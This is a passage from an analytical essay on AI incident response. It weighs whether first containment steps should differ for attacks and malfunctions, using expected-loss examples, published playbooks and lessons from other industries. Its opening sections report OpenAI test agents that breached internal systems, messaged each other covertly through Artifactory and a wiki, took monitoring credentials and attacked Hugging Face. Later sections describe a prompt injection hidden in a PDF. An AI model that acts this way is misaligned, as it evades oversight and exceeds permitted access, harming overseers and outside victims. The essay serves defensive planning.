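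One explanation is that a conventional security response missed an emergent cause. The responders closed the route the agents had used but did not change the models. OpenAI notes that the agents that set up the new board ran on a model trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. That model had probably learned to look for other ways out.

OpenAI's responders revoked the agents' credentials and limited what agents could request from Artifactory, so they knew the agents were responsible, not an outside hacker. Hugging Face took similar steps a week later. Unlike Hugging Face, OpenAI could have kept the agents switched off until it knew why they had done it.

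The other explanation is that the responders never learned what another team had seen in May. OpenAI supports a version of this, reporting that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. But the on-call staff knew more than those leaders did. Eight days before OpenAI opened the July incident, the staff had traced an alert to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. They had the important facts and still advised that the test didn't need to stop.

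It is also unclear whether the July responders knew about the board. Willison's timeline and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), both based on the Black Hat talk, list clearing the board among OpenAI's steps after the outage. In its August summary, OpenAI calls this a side effect of rebuilding the service. If staff deleted the messages on purpose, someone involved in the response knew they existed.

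OpenAI may also have noticed its agents on another occasion. Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found OpenAI's agents communicating on a public German wiki, where their activity stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had probably seen the agents and shut them down. The evidence is circumstantial, and it matters to the July decision only if the visits came before that decision.

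Poor communication probably contributed, but it can't explain the decision on 27 June. The on-call staff seem to have lacked a rule that unauthorised communication between agents was a reason to stop a test. OpenAI has since started writing such rules, because behaviour like this doesn't always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". The rules will define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is adding these rules to its existing AI safety response plan as a special procedure, rather than writing a separate plan.

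Pressure to keep testing may also have mattered. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives the company wasn't monitoring its tests properly. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. If this is accurate, classifying incidents better would have changed little unless someone also had the authority to delay a test.

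Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI or from journalists, because the METR and Redwood Research investigation did not cover the company's response. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the limits of that investigation "terrifying". An outside review of the messages staff exchanged between late May and 7 July could probably establish who knew what.

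### How far the case generalises

The agents ran under unusual conditions, with reduced safeguards and instructions to hack something, and OpenAI had trained the prototype to be highly persistent. In a later experiment, the company found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The rate at which these agents joined an attack is therefore a poor guide to how an office assistant will behave.

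Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. If any of these incidents affected an outsider, the victim could reasonably have called it an attack while the developer called it a malfunction. A response plan that uses those labels has to specify whose point of view it takes.

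A single case can't show that a different plan would have prevented the intrusion. The closest comparison is between OpenAI's two responses. In early July it repaired the software and restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. Later that month it stopped the tests and locked the prototype away. A model that isn't running can't do anything, so the second response doesn't show whether a milder measure would have been enough. OpenAI believes that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so detecting the breach would have been easier for them than for any monitor running in July.

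## When does knowing the cause change the first containment step?

Hugging Face shut out its intruder without knowing whose agents had broken in, because every step it took was worth taking regardless of whose they were. Other teams may have to choose between a step that suits an attack and one that suits a malfunction, usually before they know which they face. Brennen (2026), of the investment firm In-Q-Tel, warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, so that the team knows what to do with the system during those weeks.

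### What published playbooks prepare for

Some of the main guides define AI incidents broadly but give detailed instructions only for attacks. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) includes the case of Air Canada, which had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot invented a fare policy with no attacker involved. OWASP also suggests that organisations work out how to contain a system that is itself producing false or harmful actions. But its guidance for specific events covers only attacks on AI systems, supply chains and outside model providers. It has separate diagnostic lists for "AI compromise" and "cyber compromise", but none for a system that nobody has compromised.

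The Coalition for Secure AI leaves a similar gap. It counts bias and model drift (a decline in accuracy as incoming data changes) as AI incidents and advises companies to keep playbooks for both, but all six of its sample playbooks are for attacks. The prompt injection playbook uses software to scan prompts, retrieved documents and the agent's settings for known malicious patterns. If the scan finds none, the workflow ends. When the office agent emailed the contracts to the wrong Dana, the scan would have found nothing, and the workflow would have ended with the agent still able to send email.

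The coalition's general containment list would have worked better, because most of its measures, such as disabling tools or having a person approve actions, can help with either kind of incident. Only the advice to block malicious inputs is specific to attacks.

bnh.ai's *Phase III* (2020), a containment checklist from a firm that combines legal and technical expertise, does divide incidents by cause. For an AI failure, responders compare the system's outputs with its documented purpose and check whether its inputs have drifted. For an attacker, they search for unauthorised files and processes and replay old network traffic. However, both lists come under a single instruction to identify and isolate the affected systems. The cause changes where responders look, but they isolate what they find either way.

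The checklist does include one choice that presupposes an attacker, and it comes at the top. Responders follow a plan, agreed beforehand, either to "watch and learn" or to "disrupt and disconnect". Brennen also wants company policy to cover this choice.

Other guidance bases containment on what responders can see. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends disabling an agent's tools or making them read-only if an incident looks like tool abuse. If the AI's output seems to have been handled unsafely, it recommends disabling any feature that displays or runs that output. The Coalition for Secure AI also varies containment by the system's design. For example, responders clear the history of a chatbot with memory but disable an agent's tools. Monday's leak and Thursday's would get the same first step under either method.

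In Japan, the AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) concentrates on how well an organisation can observe and control its AI. An organisation that can control a system without observing it tends to shut down too much, because it can't find the faulty part. The book describes three hypothetical incidents:

- A hidden instruction makes a factory's planning agent ship goods in the middle of the night.
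- Mislabelled training data causes a support tool to give a business partner wrong instructions.
- An attacker alters a call centre's reference answers, and the AI starts telling customers that all returns are free.

The recommended response is much the same for the accident as for the two attacks: isolate the faulty part and keep the rest running.

To do this, responders have to locate the fault, but they don't have to know who caused it. The call centre can switch to a backup set of answers once it knows the current set is wrong, whether an attacker or a careless employee changed it. Locating the fault may still be hard. In these scenarios another AI system finds it in the logs almost immediately, but the AI Safety Institute presents that ability as a goal for the future.

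### The cost of guessing wrong

Sometimes no single step is good in both cases. The choice then depends on how likely an attack is and how much each wrong guess would cost. Let p be the probability of an attack. Let D_A be the extra loss from treating an attack as a malfunction, and D_E the extra loss from treating a malfunction as an attack. The team's expected extra loss is p·D_A if it assumes a malfunction and (1 − p)·D_E if it assumes an attack. Assuming an attack is therefore better when

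p·D_A > (1 − p)·D_E

which is the same as

p > D_E / (D_E + D_A)

Suppose the company with the office agent is choosing between two responses, with these illustrative losses in thousands of dollars:

| Response | Loss if attack | Loss if malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the agent and change its credentials | 100 | 150 |
| Roll back the model alone | 900 | 50 |

Rolling back during an attack leaves the organization exposed because the attacker's document and any stolen passwords still work. If the agent has only malfunctioned, isolating it disrupts work more than a rollback would, because staff lose the agent while the team changes passwords that nobody stole.

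Here D_A is 900 − 100 = 800 and D_E is 150 − 50 = 100, so the threshold is 100/900, or about 11%. If the team puts the chance of an attack at 20%, isolating has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 150 = 140, and rolling back has an expected loss of 0.2 × 900 + 0.8 × 50 = 220. The team should therefore isolate, as it would for an attack, even though it thinks a malfunction is four times as likely.

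A lower estimate of p can make rolling back the better first step. Brennen reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 did not involve an attacker. If the team therefore set p at 5%, rolling back would have an expected loss of 92.5, against 147.5 for the alternative. But those incidents are a poor guide to today's agents. In the Agent Incident Registry, fewer than half of the events that caused harm had no known adversary.

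The losses from a containment step are easier to estimate in advance than the cause of an incident. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025) recommends listing the containment options for each AI component, the business cost of each option and who has the authority to accept that cost. Saul, who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, warns that companies that improvise can do more damage than the attacker.

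### How long a diagnosis is worth waiting for

If the team knew the cause for certain, it could always choose the response with the smaller loss. Its expected loss would be 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60, which is 80 less than the 140 it expects from isolating the agent straight away. In general, a certain diagnosis reduces expected loss by at most the smaller of p·D_A and (1 − p)·D_E, because it saves only the extra loss the team would expect from its better guess.

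If the incident does 20 units of harm per hour while the team investigates, that harm cancels the 80-unit benefit of a diagnosis after 4 hours. A team that expects the investigation to take longer should isolate the agent immediately.

Real tests are worth less than certainty. Take the log search from the earlier Bayes' theorem example, which finds a document with embedded instructions in 90% of attacks and 10% of other incidents. The team isolates the agent if the search finds such a document and rolls back the model if it doesn't:

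| Search result | Response | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Document found | Isolate | 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 150 = 30 |
| Nothing found | Roll back | 0.2 × 0.1 × 900 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 50 = 54 |

The total is 84, so the search is worth 140 − 84 = 56, or a little under three hours of waiting.

A second test may not help with this decision. Once the search has found a document, replaying the run without that document puts the probability of an attack at either 22% or 91%. Both figures are well above 11%, so the team should isolate the agent without waiting for the replay, though the replay may still be essential for the repair.

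The steady rate of 20 an hour is probably the least realistic part of the example. Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a person reviews the first one, and advises responders not to wait until they are certain of the cause. At OpenAI in July, responders who spent four hours thinking would have acted too late to protect the stored secrets that the agents read.

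### Buying time with a holding step

The team can take a holding step instead of guessing or waiting. A holding step reduces the harm whatever the cause and is easy to undo. For example, the mail server could hold the office agent's outgoing messages for a person to approve while the agent continued reading and drafting. This would have stopped the contracts from leaving on either day if the reviewer noticed the recipient.

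If the holding step cuts the cost to 2 an hour, including the inconvenience to staff, the team can investigate for 80/2 = 40 hours before isolating the agent at the start would have been the better choice. Microsoft similarly takes emergency measures in the first hour, then widens its protections over the next 24 hours. It treats both stages as temporary measures that give it time to make a permanent fix.

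Officials also favour steps that a team can undo. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man says containment should be reversible. CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents with the NSA and agencies from four other countries. The agencies advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until testing methods and standards mature, according to the website TinyFish, which quotes the guidance.

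Even forty hours is much less than the weeks Brennen expects some investigations to take. The holding step in this example could last three weeks, or 504 hours, only if it cost less than about $160 an hour. A company could get closer to that rate if staff had another way to do the agent's work. Otherwise, it may have to move from the holding step to one of the costlier responses before it knows the cause.

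The agent must also be unable to interfere with the containment step. The AI Safety Institute recommends a separate control interface, with higher privileges, that keeps working when the AI system misbehaves. OpenAI's agents, for example, obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) is more sceptical that ordinary plans can cover both cases. It argues that these plans assume a human adversary, and that containing a model means correcting its behaviour. This is a good argument for a different repair, but correcting a model usually requires some idea of what went wrong, and the company can hold its email before it knows. The harder objections concern cases where the hold itself does damage or doesn't work.

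### Intruders who notice

In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), agencies from five countries warn that an intruder who notices hasty containment may hide their tracks or set off ransomware. Blocking the intruder's servers may achieve little because replacements are cheap, and the defenders lose sight of what the intruder is doing. Changing passwords too early can also fail, since the intruder probably has more than one password.

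The agencies therefore advise responders to collect evidence first and then choose measures that won't alert the intruder, which conflicts with Microsoft's contain-first rule. Neither order is always right. If an intruder has been quietly reading files for months, another day of observation may do little further harm, but an agent that is emailing contracts to strangers does more damage with every message.

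In the office agent example, suppose a visible shutdown has a 10% chance of provoking an attacker into doing another 2,000 of damage. If the chance that there is an attacker is 20%, the visible shutdown adds 0.2 × 0.1 × 2,000 = 40 to the expected loss. Each hour's delay in taking the holding step adds 20 − 2 = 18. The team can therefore spend a little over two hours arranging a quieter version before the delay adds more expected loss than it avoids.

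The risk of alerting an intruder is mostly a reason to make the common step quieter. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes one quieter version, in which responders contain the affected accounts by reducing their privileges. For the office agent, the mail server could accept each message and hold it without returning an error. If there turns out to be no intruder, the company has lost little by acting quietly.

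Knowing the cause can change the first step in one case, when a team wants to leave an intruder connected for a while to learn which other accounts and machines they control. This makes sense only if there is good evidence of a person with other ways in, and if someone with authority has agreed to the risk beforehand, as the *Phase III* checklist requires. It would have been a bad choice on Monday, because the attacker needed only the agent and the next folder would also have been lost while the team watched.

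### Evidence that a restart destroys

Restarting a system can erase whatever exists only in its working memory, which may include the best record of what happened. The loss is worse with AI systems because a replay may not reproduce the failure, so the Coalition for Secure AI advises keeping the model's raw output.

Investigators need this evidence in both kinds of incident. If the company wipes the agent's memory, it may lose the planted instruction from Monday's incident and the reason the agent chose the wrong Dana in Thursday's. It also loses the benefit of the log search, which was worth 56 in the example. The company can avoid these losses by pausing the agent without ending its process and copying its memory, prompts and queued tasks before anyone restarts it. This improves the common first step without making it depend on the cause.

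Companies have to record much of the evidence before an incident. Saul finds that they often lack records such as prompt logs, model version histories and traces of an agent's decisions, which nobody can collect afterwards. CISA (2020) recommends keeping critical logs for at least a year. For AI systems, this may conflict with privacy rules because the logs contain whatever users typed. Microsoft advises companies to settle that conflict before an incident, when there is less pressure.

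### Rolling back to the same flaw

A team can roll back the model without knowing the cause, but this helps only if the earlier version lacks the flaw. Last month's model would probably follow the white text in Monday's PDF too, and might have just as much trouble with the two Danas. OWASP lists returning to a "known-good version" as a recovery option, but a team can't tell which version is good until it knows roughly when the problem began.

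This can remove the case for a rollback. The loss of 50 in the example assumes that the rollback fixes a malfunction. Suppose it works only half the time, and the loss is 250 when it fails. The expected loss from rolling back during a malfunction is then 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 250 = 150, the same as for isolating the agent. D_E falls to zero, so isolating is at least as good as rolling back, whatever the chance of an attack.

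Switching to a different model, as the AI Safety Institute suggests, may avoid the flaw, but models from different companies can share weaknesses, such as the tendency to invent package names in Churilov's study. A company that uses a model through an outside provider's interface may be unable to return to an earlier version. OWASP advises such companies to cut the connection and replace the associated keys if they suspect a supply chain attack.

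A rollback is a sensible early step when the harm began soon after an update, as with the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. Responders don't need to know whether somebody poisoned the update or the developer made a mistake, because returning to the earlier version undoes either one. The first step here should depend on timing, because responders can check that in the change log within minutes, much sooner than they can establish the cause.

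### Services that are costly to stop

Stopping an AI system can cause harm. Saul writes that killing an agent partway through its work corrupts the systems that depend on its results, and that isolating the database a model searches can take down a live service. Companies also tend to have no inventory of the accounts and keys their AI systems create, so they can't tell which part of the business will fail when they revoke one.

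These losses occur whether or not there is an attacker. Let S be the extra loss from stopping the service. In the example, the loss from isolating the agent becomes 100 + S during an attack and 150 + S during a malfunction, while the losses from a rollback stay the same. The threshold becomes (100 + S)/900.

| Extra cost of stopping (S) | Chance of attack needed to justify isolating | Better choice if p = 20% | Value of a certain diagnosis if p = 20% |
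|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | Isolate | 80 |
| 80 | 20% | Equal | 144 |
| 300 | 44% | Roll back | 100 |
| 800 | 100% | Roll back | 0 |

Knowing the cause helps most when the two responses are nearly equal. When S is 80, the team could wait about seven hours for a certain diagnosis, even with harm of 20 an hour. When S reaches 800, isolating the agent is never the better choice, so a diagnosis can't change the decision. This might apply to a hospital system that is very dangerous to stop. Its operators would need a way to limit the AI while keeping the service running, such as having staff approve its decisions or do the work themselves.

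So the plan needs a branch here, but it should depend on the service rather than the attacker. Saul's decision trees likewise start with what the component does for the business. OWASP similarly advises responders to check which critical processes depend on a model before taking it offline. A company can do this work before any incident, as engineers in other industries do when they decide in advance whether a safety system should fail open or closed.

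### Attackers who trip the shutdown

Attackers can exploit an automatic holding step. If unusual output always pauses the office agent, anyone who can provoke unusual output can switch the agent off. An attacker might email the company a stream of documents containing crude planted instructions, without expecting the agent to obey them. At a loss of 2 an hour, keeping the agent paused for 30 days would lose the company 1,440, more than any single loss in the original example. Making the trigger less sensitive would reduce this risk but let more real leaks through.

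A narrower pause helps with both attacks and the system's own failures. When an injected instruction comes from a user, the Coalition for Secure AI's playbook calls for suspending only that user's session. The office agent could likewise set aside one supplier's documents and keep working with the rest. This also limits the disruption from a false alarm.

Responders can make the pause this narrow only if they can identify the source. Tech Policy Press (2024) describes a similar problem for a developer whose model is helping a hostile group carry out cyberattacks. The developer can restrict the group's accounts if it can identify them. Otherwise, it may have to allow access only to users it has already vetted, which penalises everyone else. That case is misuse, but responders face the same problem with an attacker who keeps triggering the shutdown.

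The first time the shutdown trips, the team can respond the same way whether the cause is an attack or a malfunction. After several trips in a row, the right containment step depends on the cause. If the agent is malfunctioning, the team should normally keep it paused until there is a fix. If somebody is tripping the shutdown deliberately, a long pause gives them what they want, so the team should find and block the source in order to restore the agent for everyone else. The plan therefore needs a limit on how many trips can occur before a person looks for a common sender, document or account.

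## What have other industries learned from facing both accidents and attacks?

Refineries, nuclear plants and stock exchanges had automatic shutdowns long before anyone needed to stop an AI agent, and they have had to cope with both faults and attackers. Engineers who study such systems disagree about how far to prepare for the two together. Resilience engineers plan around what an organisation must keep doing, whatever disrupts it. Many security engineers reply that attackers are a different kind of problem because they react to the defence.

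### Preparing for disruption of any origin

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that serious accidents are almost inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that operators can't step in. Small faults then combine, and an extra safety device may only add another interaction. OpenAI's Artifactory service had some of this complexity, since agents used a tool for installing software as a message board.

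Perrow thought society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power. Resilience engineering, which took shape in the early 2000s, is more hopeful and studies how organisations keep going. *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (Hollnagel, 2010) defines resilience as the ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance, and so to sustain operations "under both expected and unexpected conditions". In *Resilience Engineering*, Hollnagel cites an earlier definition, from 2006, that covered only major mishaps and continuous stress. Neither definition depends on whether somebody caused the disturbance on purpose.

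Hollnagel divides resilience into four abilities. The right-hand column applies them to the office agent that emailed contracts to outsiders.

| Ability | What the organisation must be able to do | For the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Know what to do, and have the resources to do it in time | Hold outgoing email, with enough staff to review it |
| Monitor | Watch for signs that come before trouble | Count emails to outside addresses the agent has never used |
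| Anticipate | Consider changes further ahead | Ask what a new model version or a new tool could do |
| Learn | Change its behaviour after experience | Study correctly addressed emails as well as leaks |

He finds that very few organisations make a serious effort to anticipate. He also claims that a resilient organisation must be safe, since fewer things go wrong if more things go right. This holds only if the total number of things done stays the same. An agent that sends 1,000 emails a week and misdirects 1% of them makes 10 mistakes a week. If the company halves the error rate and then trusts the agent with 10,000 emails a week, the agent makes 50.

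David Woods, another founder of the field, focuses more on what happens when events go beyond the plan. He extends the military saying that no plan survives first contact with the enemy to any "disaster-in-the-making", in slides published by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2022). In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) calls a system brittle if its performance collapses once events push it past its limits. Graceful extensibility is the opposite, the ability to stretch past those limits by finding new resources and changing priorities. Hospital emergency departments do this after an accident with many casualties.

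The practical danger is saturation, when demands use up all of a system's capacity to respond. Suppose the company holds the agent's email for approval, and one reviewer can check 40 messages an hour while the agent writes 60. After an eight-hour day the backlog is 160 messages, and the reviewer may well have started approving messages without reading them. An attacker or an agent stuck in a loop could fill the queue this way, and in both cases the company needs more reviewers or a limit on the agent's output.

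Woods also describes three ways organisations lose the ability to adapt. Their responses fall behind events, their teams pursue conflicting local goals, or they stick to their view of the situation after the evidence has changed. OpenAI's on-call staff arguably did the last of these in June 2026, when they let the test continue after discovering the message board. All three breakdowns can occur with or without an attacker.

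The security engineer Kelly Shortridge has applied these ideas to attacks on software. *Building and Delivering*, a chapter of her O'Reilly book on security chaos engineering, covers how teams can identify a system's critical functions, invest in making them resilient to attack, and make the interactions between the system's parts more linear, which directly addresses Perrow's concern. Chaos engineering means deliberately causing small failures to see how the system and its staff cope. The company could run two such drills on its office agent, one with an instruction hidden in a PDF and one with a second Dana in the address book, to see whether the same alarm and the same people catch both.

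IRGC (2018), a risk governance body, explains that analysts do not have to identify every threat before they ask how a system performs without one of its critical functions. A containment plan can use the same idea. For example, staff can rehearse working without an agent's email access without first agreeing on why it had to be removed. The evidence for resilience engineering as a whole is weaker, because it comes mostly from case studies and it is easy to call an organisation resilient once it has survived.

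### STPA-Sec, step by step

STPA-Sec turns a similar outlook into a procedure. William Young and Nancy Leveson adapted it from STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding hazards in complex systems such as aircraft and power plants. STPA treats a loss as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works. For example, when a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, usually the missile worked but the crew was mistaken about what was in the sky. The crew gives the same order whether its radar feed failed by accident or an enemy faked it.

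The method therefore starts with losses and leaves attackers until the last step. For the office agent, it might go like this:

1. **Losses.** The company can't accept confidential contracts reaching outsiders. It also can't accept staff being unable to send contracts that a deal depends on.
2. **Hazards.** A confidential file can leave the company for a recipient who has no right to see it.
3. **Control structure.** An employee gives the agent a request, and the agent gives the mail server a command. Information flows back through delivery notices and logs. Each controller acts on some picture of what it controls, and the agent's picture includes who "Dana" is.
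4. **Unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command, here "send", and asks how it could lead to a loss. STPA has four standard ways.
5. **Causal scenarios.** The analyst asks what could bring about each unsafe action, and only now includes people who mean harm.

The fourth step gives a short table:

| How a command can be unsafe | "Send" for the office agent |
|---|---|
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The agent sends the contracts to an outsider |
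| Nobody gives it when the situation requires it | The agent leaves a signed contract unsent on the day of a deadline |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent sends the contracts before the employee has confirmed the recipient |
| It goes on too long or stops too soon | The agent keeps forwarding new contracts after a project has ended |

In the fifth step, the first row alone has several possible causes. A stranger may have planted text in a PDF, the address book may contain two Danas, or an attacker may have changed the address in Dana's entry. In all three cases, it would help to require a person's confirmation before the mail server releases a confidential attachment to an outside address. Responders can also use the analysis to identify which command to block during an incident, before they know what caused it.

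But the rule doesn't work equally well against all three causes. If the confirmation screen shows only the name "Dana", the employee will approve the wrong address, because the screen takes that name from the address book the attacker has changed. The designer has to think about an attacker to see that the screen must show the full address and check it against a separate list.

The computer scientist Fred Schneider objects to leaving this until the end, arguing that designers who don't decide on the threats first risk building a defence against the wrong adversary. Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017), in *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements*, take the opposite view for machines under computer control. They argue that the security of these systems is first a safety problem, and that threat-based solutions often come too late and ignore what the system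 is for. *SAFE and Secure* takes a middle course. Its hazard analysis includes a model of the adversary but lets analysts separate an error's immediate effect on a component from its cause.

For the office agent, both sides seem partly right. Starting from losses is a good way to find the controls the company needs, since the list of losses is much shorter than the list of possible attacks. But to decide how strong each control must be, the company must consider who might try to get round it. STPA-Sec may also fit this example less well than it fits a refinery, because a leaked contract is a flow of data, and *Data Flow Based Extension of the System Theoretic Process Analysis* reports limitations in applying the method to systems built around such flows.

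### What an adversary changes

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a book by Google engineers, opens with an accident at the company. In September 2012, Google emailed thousands of employees a new WiFi password for its buses. So many of them opened the internal password manager at once that it failed, and so did its backup. Restarting it required a smart card from a safe, but staff at one office couldn't open theirs because the combination was in the password manager, so they used a power drill. An attacker could have caused much the same trouble by flooding the service with requests, and a security measure made it harder to recover from an accident.

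The book nevertheless makes a strong case for treating the two differently. After an outage, Google's engineers usually undo the latest change first and investigate later, because a broken system "won't resist being fixed". In the same year as the WiFi accident, for example, Google traced data corruption at a Belgian data centre to a cat that had damaged a power supply outside, so there was no opponent to counter the repair. An intruder may watch the repair and work against it, so Google wants a full investigation before anyone tries to correct things.

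An engineer dealing with a crash might log in to the broken server to look around, but if the server is compromised, logging in can give the intruder an administrator's password. Google also considers it a common mistake to lock accounts before the investigation ends, or to take systems offline before understanding how far the attack has spread, because these steps can alert the intruder.

Open communication also suits outages better than intrusions. Engineers solve an outage faster if everyone can read the shared notes and chat channels, but an intruder may be reading them too. Google recommends meeting in person, or using new computers and accounts unconnected to the usual network. During recovery, it recommends keeping notes and checklists available to the repair team but not to the attacker. The company with the office agent should probably do this on both days. Its agent reads company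 documents, so even without an intruder, it might act on an investigator's notes or send them to someone.

Google's advice to investigate first is harder to apply to a fast-moving agent. Google wrote in 2020 that reviews of past incidents rarely conclude that a security team should have reacted five minutes sooner. Most intruders then worked at human speed, but an agent can send a great many emails in five minutes. The leaking office agent also fits an exception Google makes for imminent and clearly identifiable risks to vital data, systems or lives. In those cases, Google accepts that switching a system off may be right even though the attacker will notice.

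Google also handles both attacks and failures within a single framework, IMAG (Incident Management at Google). Its security and reliability teams share the same incident commander, the same roles and, ideally, the same basic training for every on-call engineer, so that they can work together under stress. The teams differ in what they do first and whom they tell. Google expects an integrated model to take time to adopt elsewhere because many organisations still give security and reliability to separate teams.

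### Failing open and failing closed

Safety and security conflict most clearly over what a system should do when part of it breaks. *Reliability, Security, and AI Risk*, a set of notes on the Google book, repeats the book's example of an electronic door lock. If the lock opens when the power fails, people can escape from a fire, but a burglar can cut the power and walk in. If it stays locked, it keeps the burglar out but traps the people inside. Engineers call the first behaviour failing open, or failing safe, and the second failing closed, or failing secure.

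Software has the same problem. Google explains that when a server can't load the list of who may read which files, a system built for reliability would let everyone in, while one built for security would let nobody in. It calls the two principles "clearly at odds". The same conflict arises for the office agent when the service that checks recipients goes down. Failing open lets the contracts leave unchecked, while failing closed stops all email, including the urgent contract for a deal that closes tonight.

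Resolving this conflict doesn't require responders to know the cause, though. When a component fails, it usually can't detect whether a disk broke or an attacker changed a file. Google says a system that puts security first should lock down in both cases, so its designers have to choose one behaviour in advance for all causes. Google advises organisations to decide the minimum security they will accept, then find ways to keep essential services running without going below it. For instance, the office agent could stop sending confidential attachments when the check fails but still send meeting invitations.

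Few response plans seem to record such choices. *Before You Learn How to Fly, Learn How to Fall* (2021), an article from ISC2, a professional body for security staff, traces the idea of fail-safe defaults to a 1975 paper and asks why incident response plans don't document it better. This matters because, during an incident, somebody has to know how a tripped safeguard will affect the rest of the business.

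Some repairs create a similar conflict. According to O'Reilly's *Design for Recovery*, the Google book's chapter on recovery, rolling back an unstable release may bring back old security holes. A reliability team could fix a crash this way and restore a vulnerability that the security team had fixed a week earlier. A shared plan is safer here than two separate ones, as long as someone checks the older version for known weaknesses before restoring it.

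Other measures help with both accidents and attacks. Google divides its systems into compartments to limit the damage from either. Responders can then freeze one compartment for analysis while they restore another, so they have less need to choose between preserving evidence and restoring service. Google also limits how much an automatic safeguard can change without a person's approval. It prefers to have servers check their own health, because an attacker could fake an outside signal and shut down the whole fleet. A company could design its AI agent's automatic pause in the same way.

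Some security engineers reject a sharp division between attacks and failures. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook, defines the subject as building systems that remain dependable in the face of malice, error or mischance. BIML (2020), a research institute for machine-learning security, argues that an unreliable and fragile system can't be secure, and lists ordinary engineering faults beside attacks in its risk analysis. This is a reason to fix weaknesses whether an attack or an accident might expose them, but it doesn't address Google's point about an intruder who watches the repair.

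### Three incidents with a hidden or disputed cause

In 2017, attackers put malware called Triton on a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety system, which halts the plant when conditions become dangerous. An indictment alleges that they wanted to disable the safety system so that they could damage the plant, according to the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system carried out two emergency shutdowns.

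After the first shutdown, in June, the plant restarted with the attackers still in its network. Julian Gutmanis, who helped with the later response, blames Schneider Electric, which made the safety system. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), he says the company treated the shutdown as a mechanical failure, which gave the attackers another two months. Schneider Electric disputes this, saying the plant did not suspect an attack when it sent the main processors to a laboratory in California. The processors had lost their memory when they lost power, so the laboratory could test only whether they worked. It found no fault and returned them.

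In August, six safety controllers shut down, and investigators found the malware. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) confirms that the people who usually supported the plant's safety system did not at first recognise the cyberattack, and that the plant called in security specialists only after repeated failures. It recommends training operators to consider an attack when they handle a fault.

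On either account of what happened in June, the plant could shut down safely before anyone knew the cause, but restarting it safely required a diagnosis. The laboratory's result should have worried everyone, because if the processors worked properly, something else had made them stop, and an attack was one of the remaining explanations.

Triton is also one of security engineers' best arguments. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that bugs in the attackers' malware caused the shutdown that exposed them. With better code, they might have disabled the safety system and left the plant unprotected. Gutmanis says the worst case was a release of toxic gas. An accident can break an emergency stop, but an attacker may deliberately target it, so a company that relies on the same stop for every cause has to defend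 it against attackers in particular.

Researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in 2010. It had changed the code that controlled uranium centrifuges in Iran, making them run at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Based on public reporting, Jeffries and colleagues say the worm likely damaged Iran's nuclear programme. Centrifuges of this type broke fairly often anyway, so the staff could plausibly blame bad parts or their own mistakes. If they only replaced the broken machines, the worm would damage the new ones too.

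A shared first step for attacks and failures would not have helped here, because the operators had no sign that they needed to take it. An automatic stop can work without identifying the cause of a problem, but it needs accurate readings, and an attacker may be falsifying them. The usual remedy is a second measurement that the attacker can't reach. For the office agent, this could be the mail server's log, which the company can compare with the agent's account of what it sent.

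In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. At the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, an automatic rule stopped trading for five seconds in E-mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise, before anyone knew what had gone wrong.

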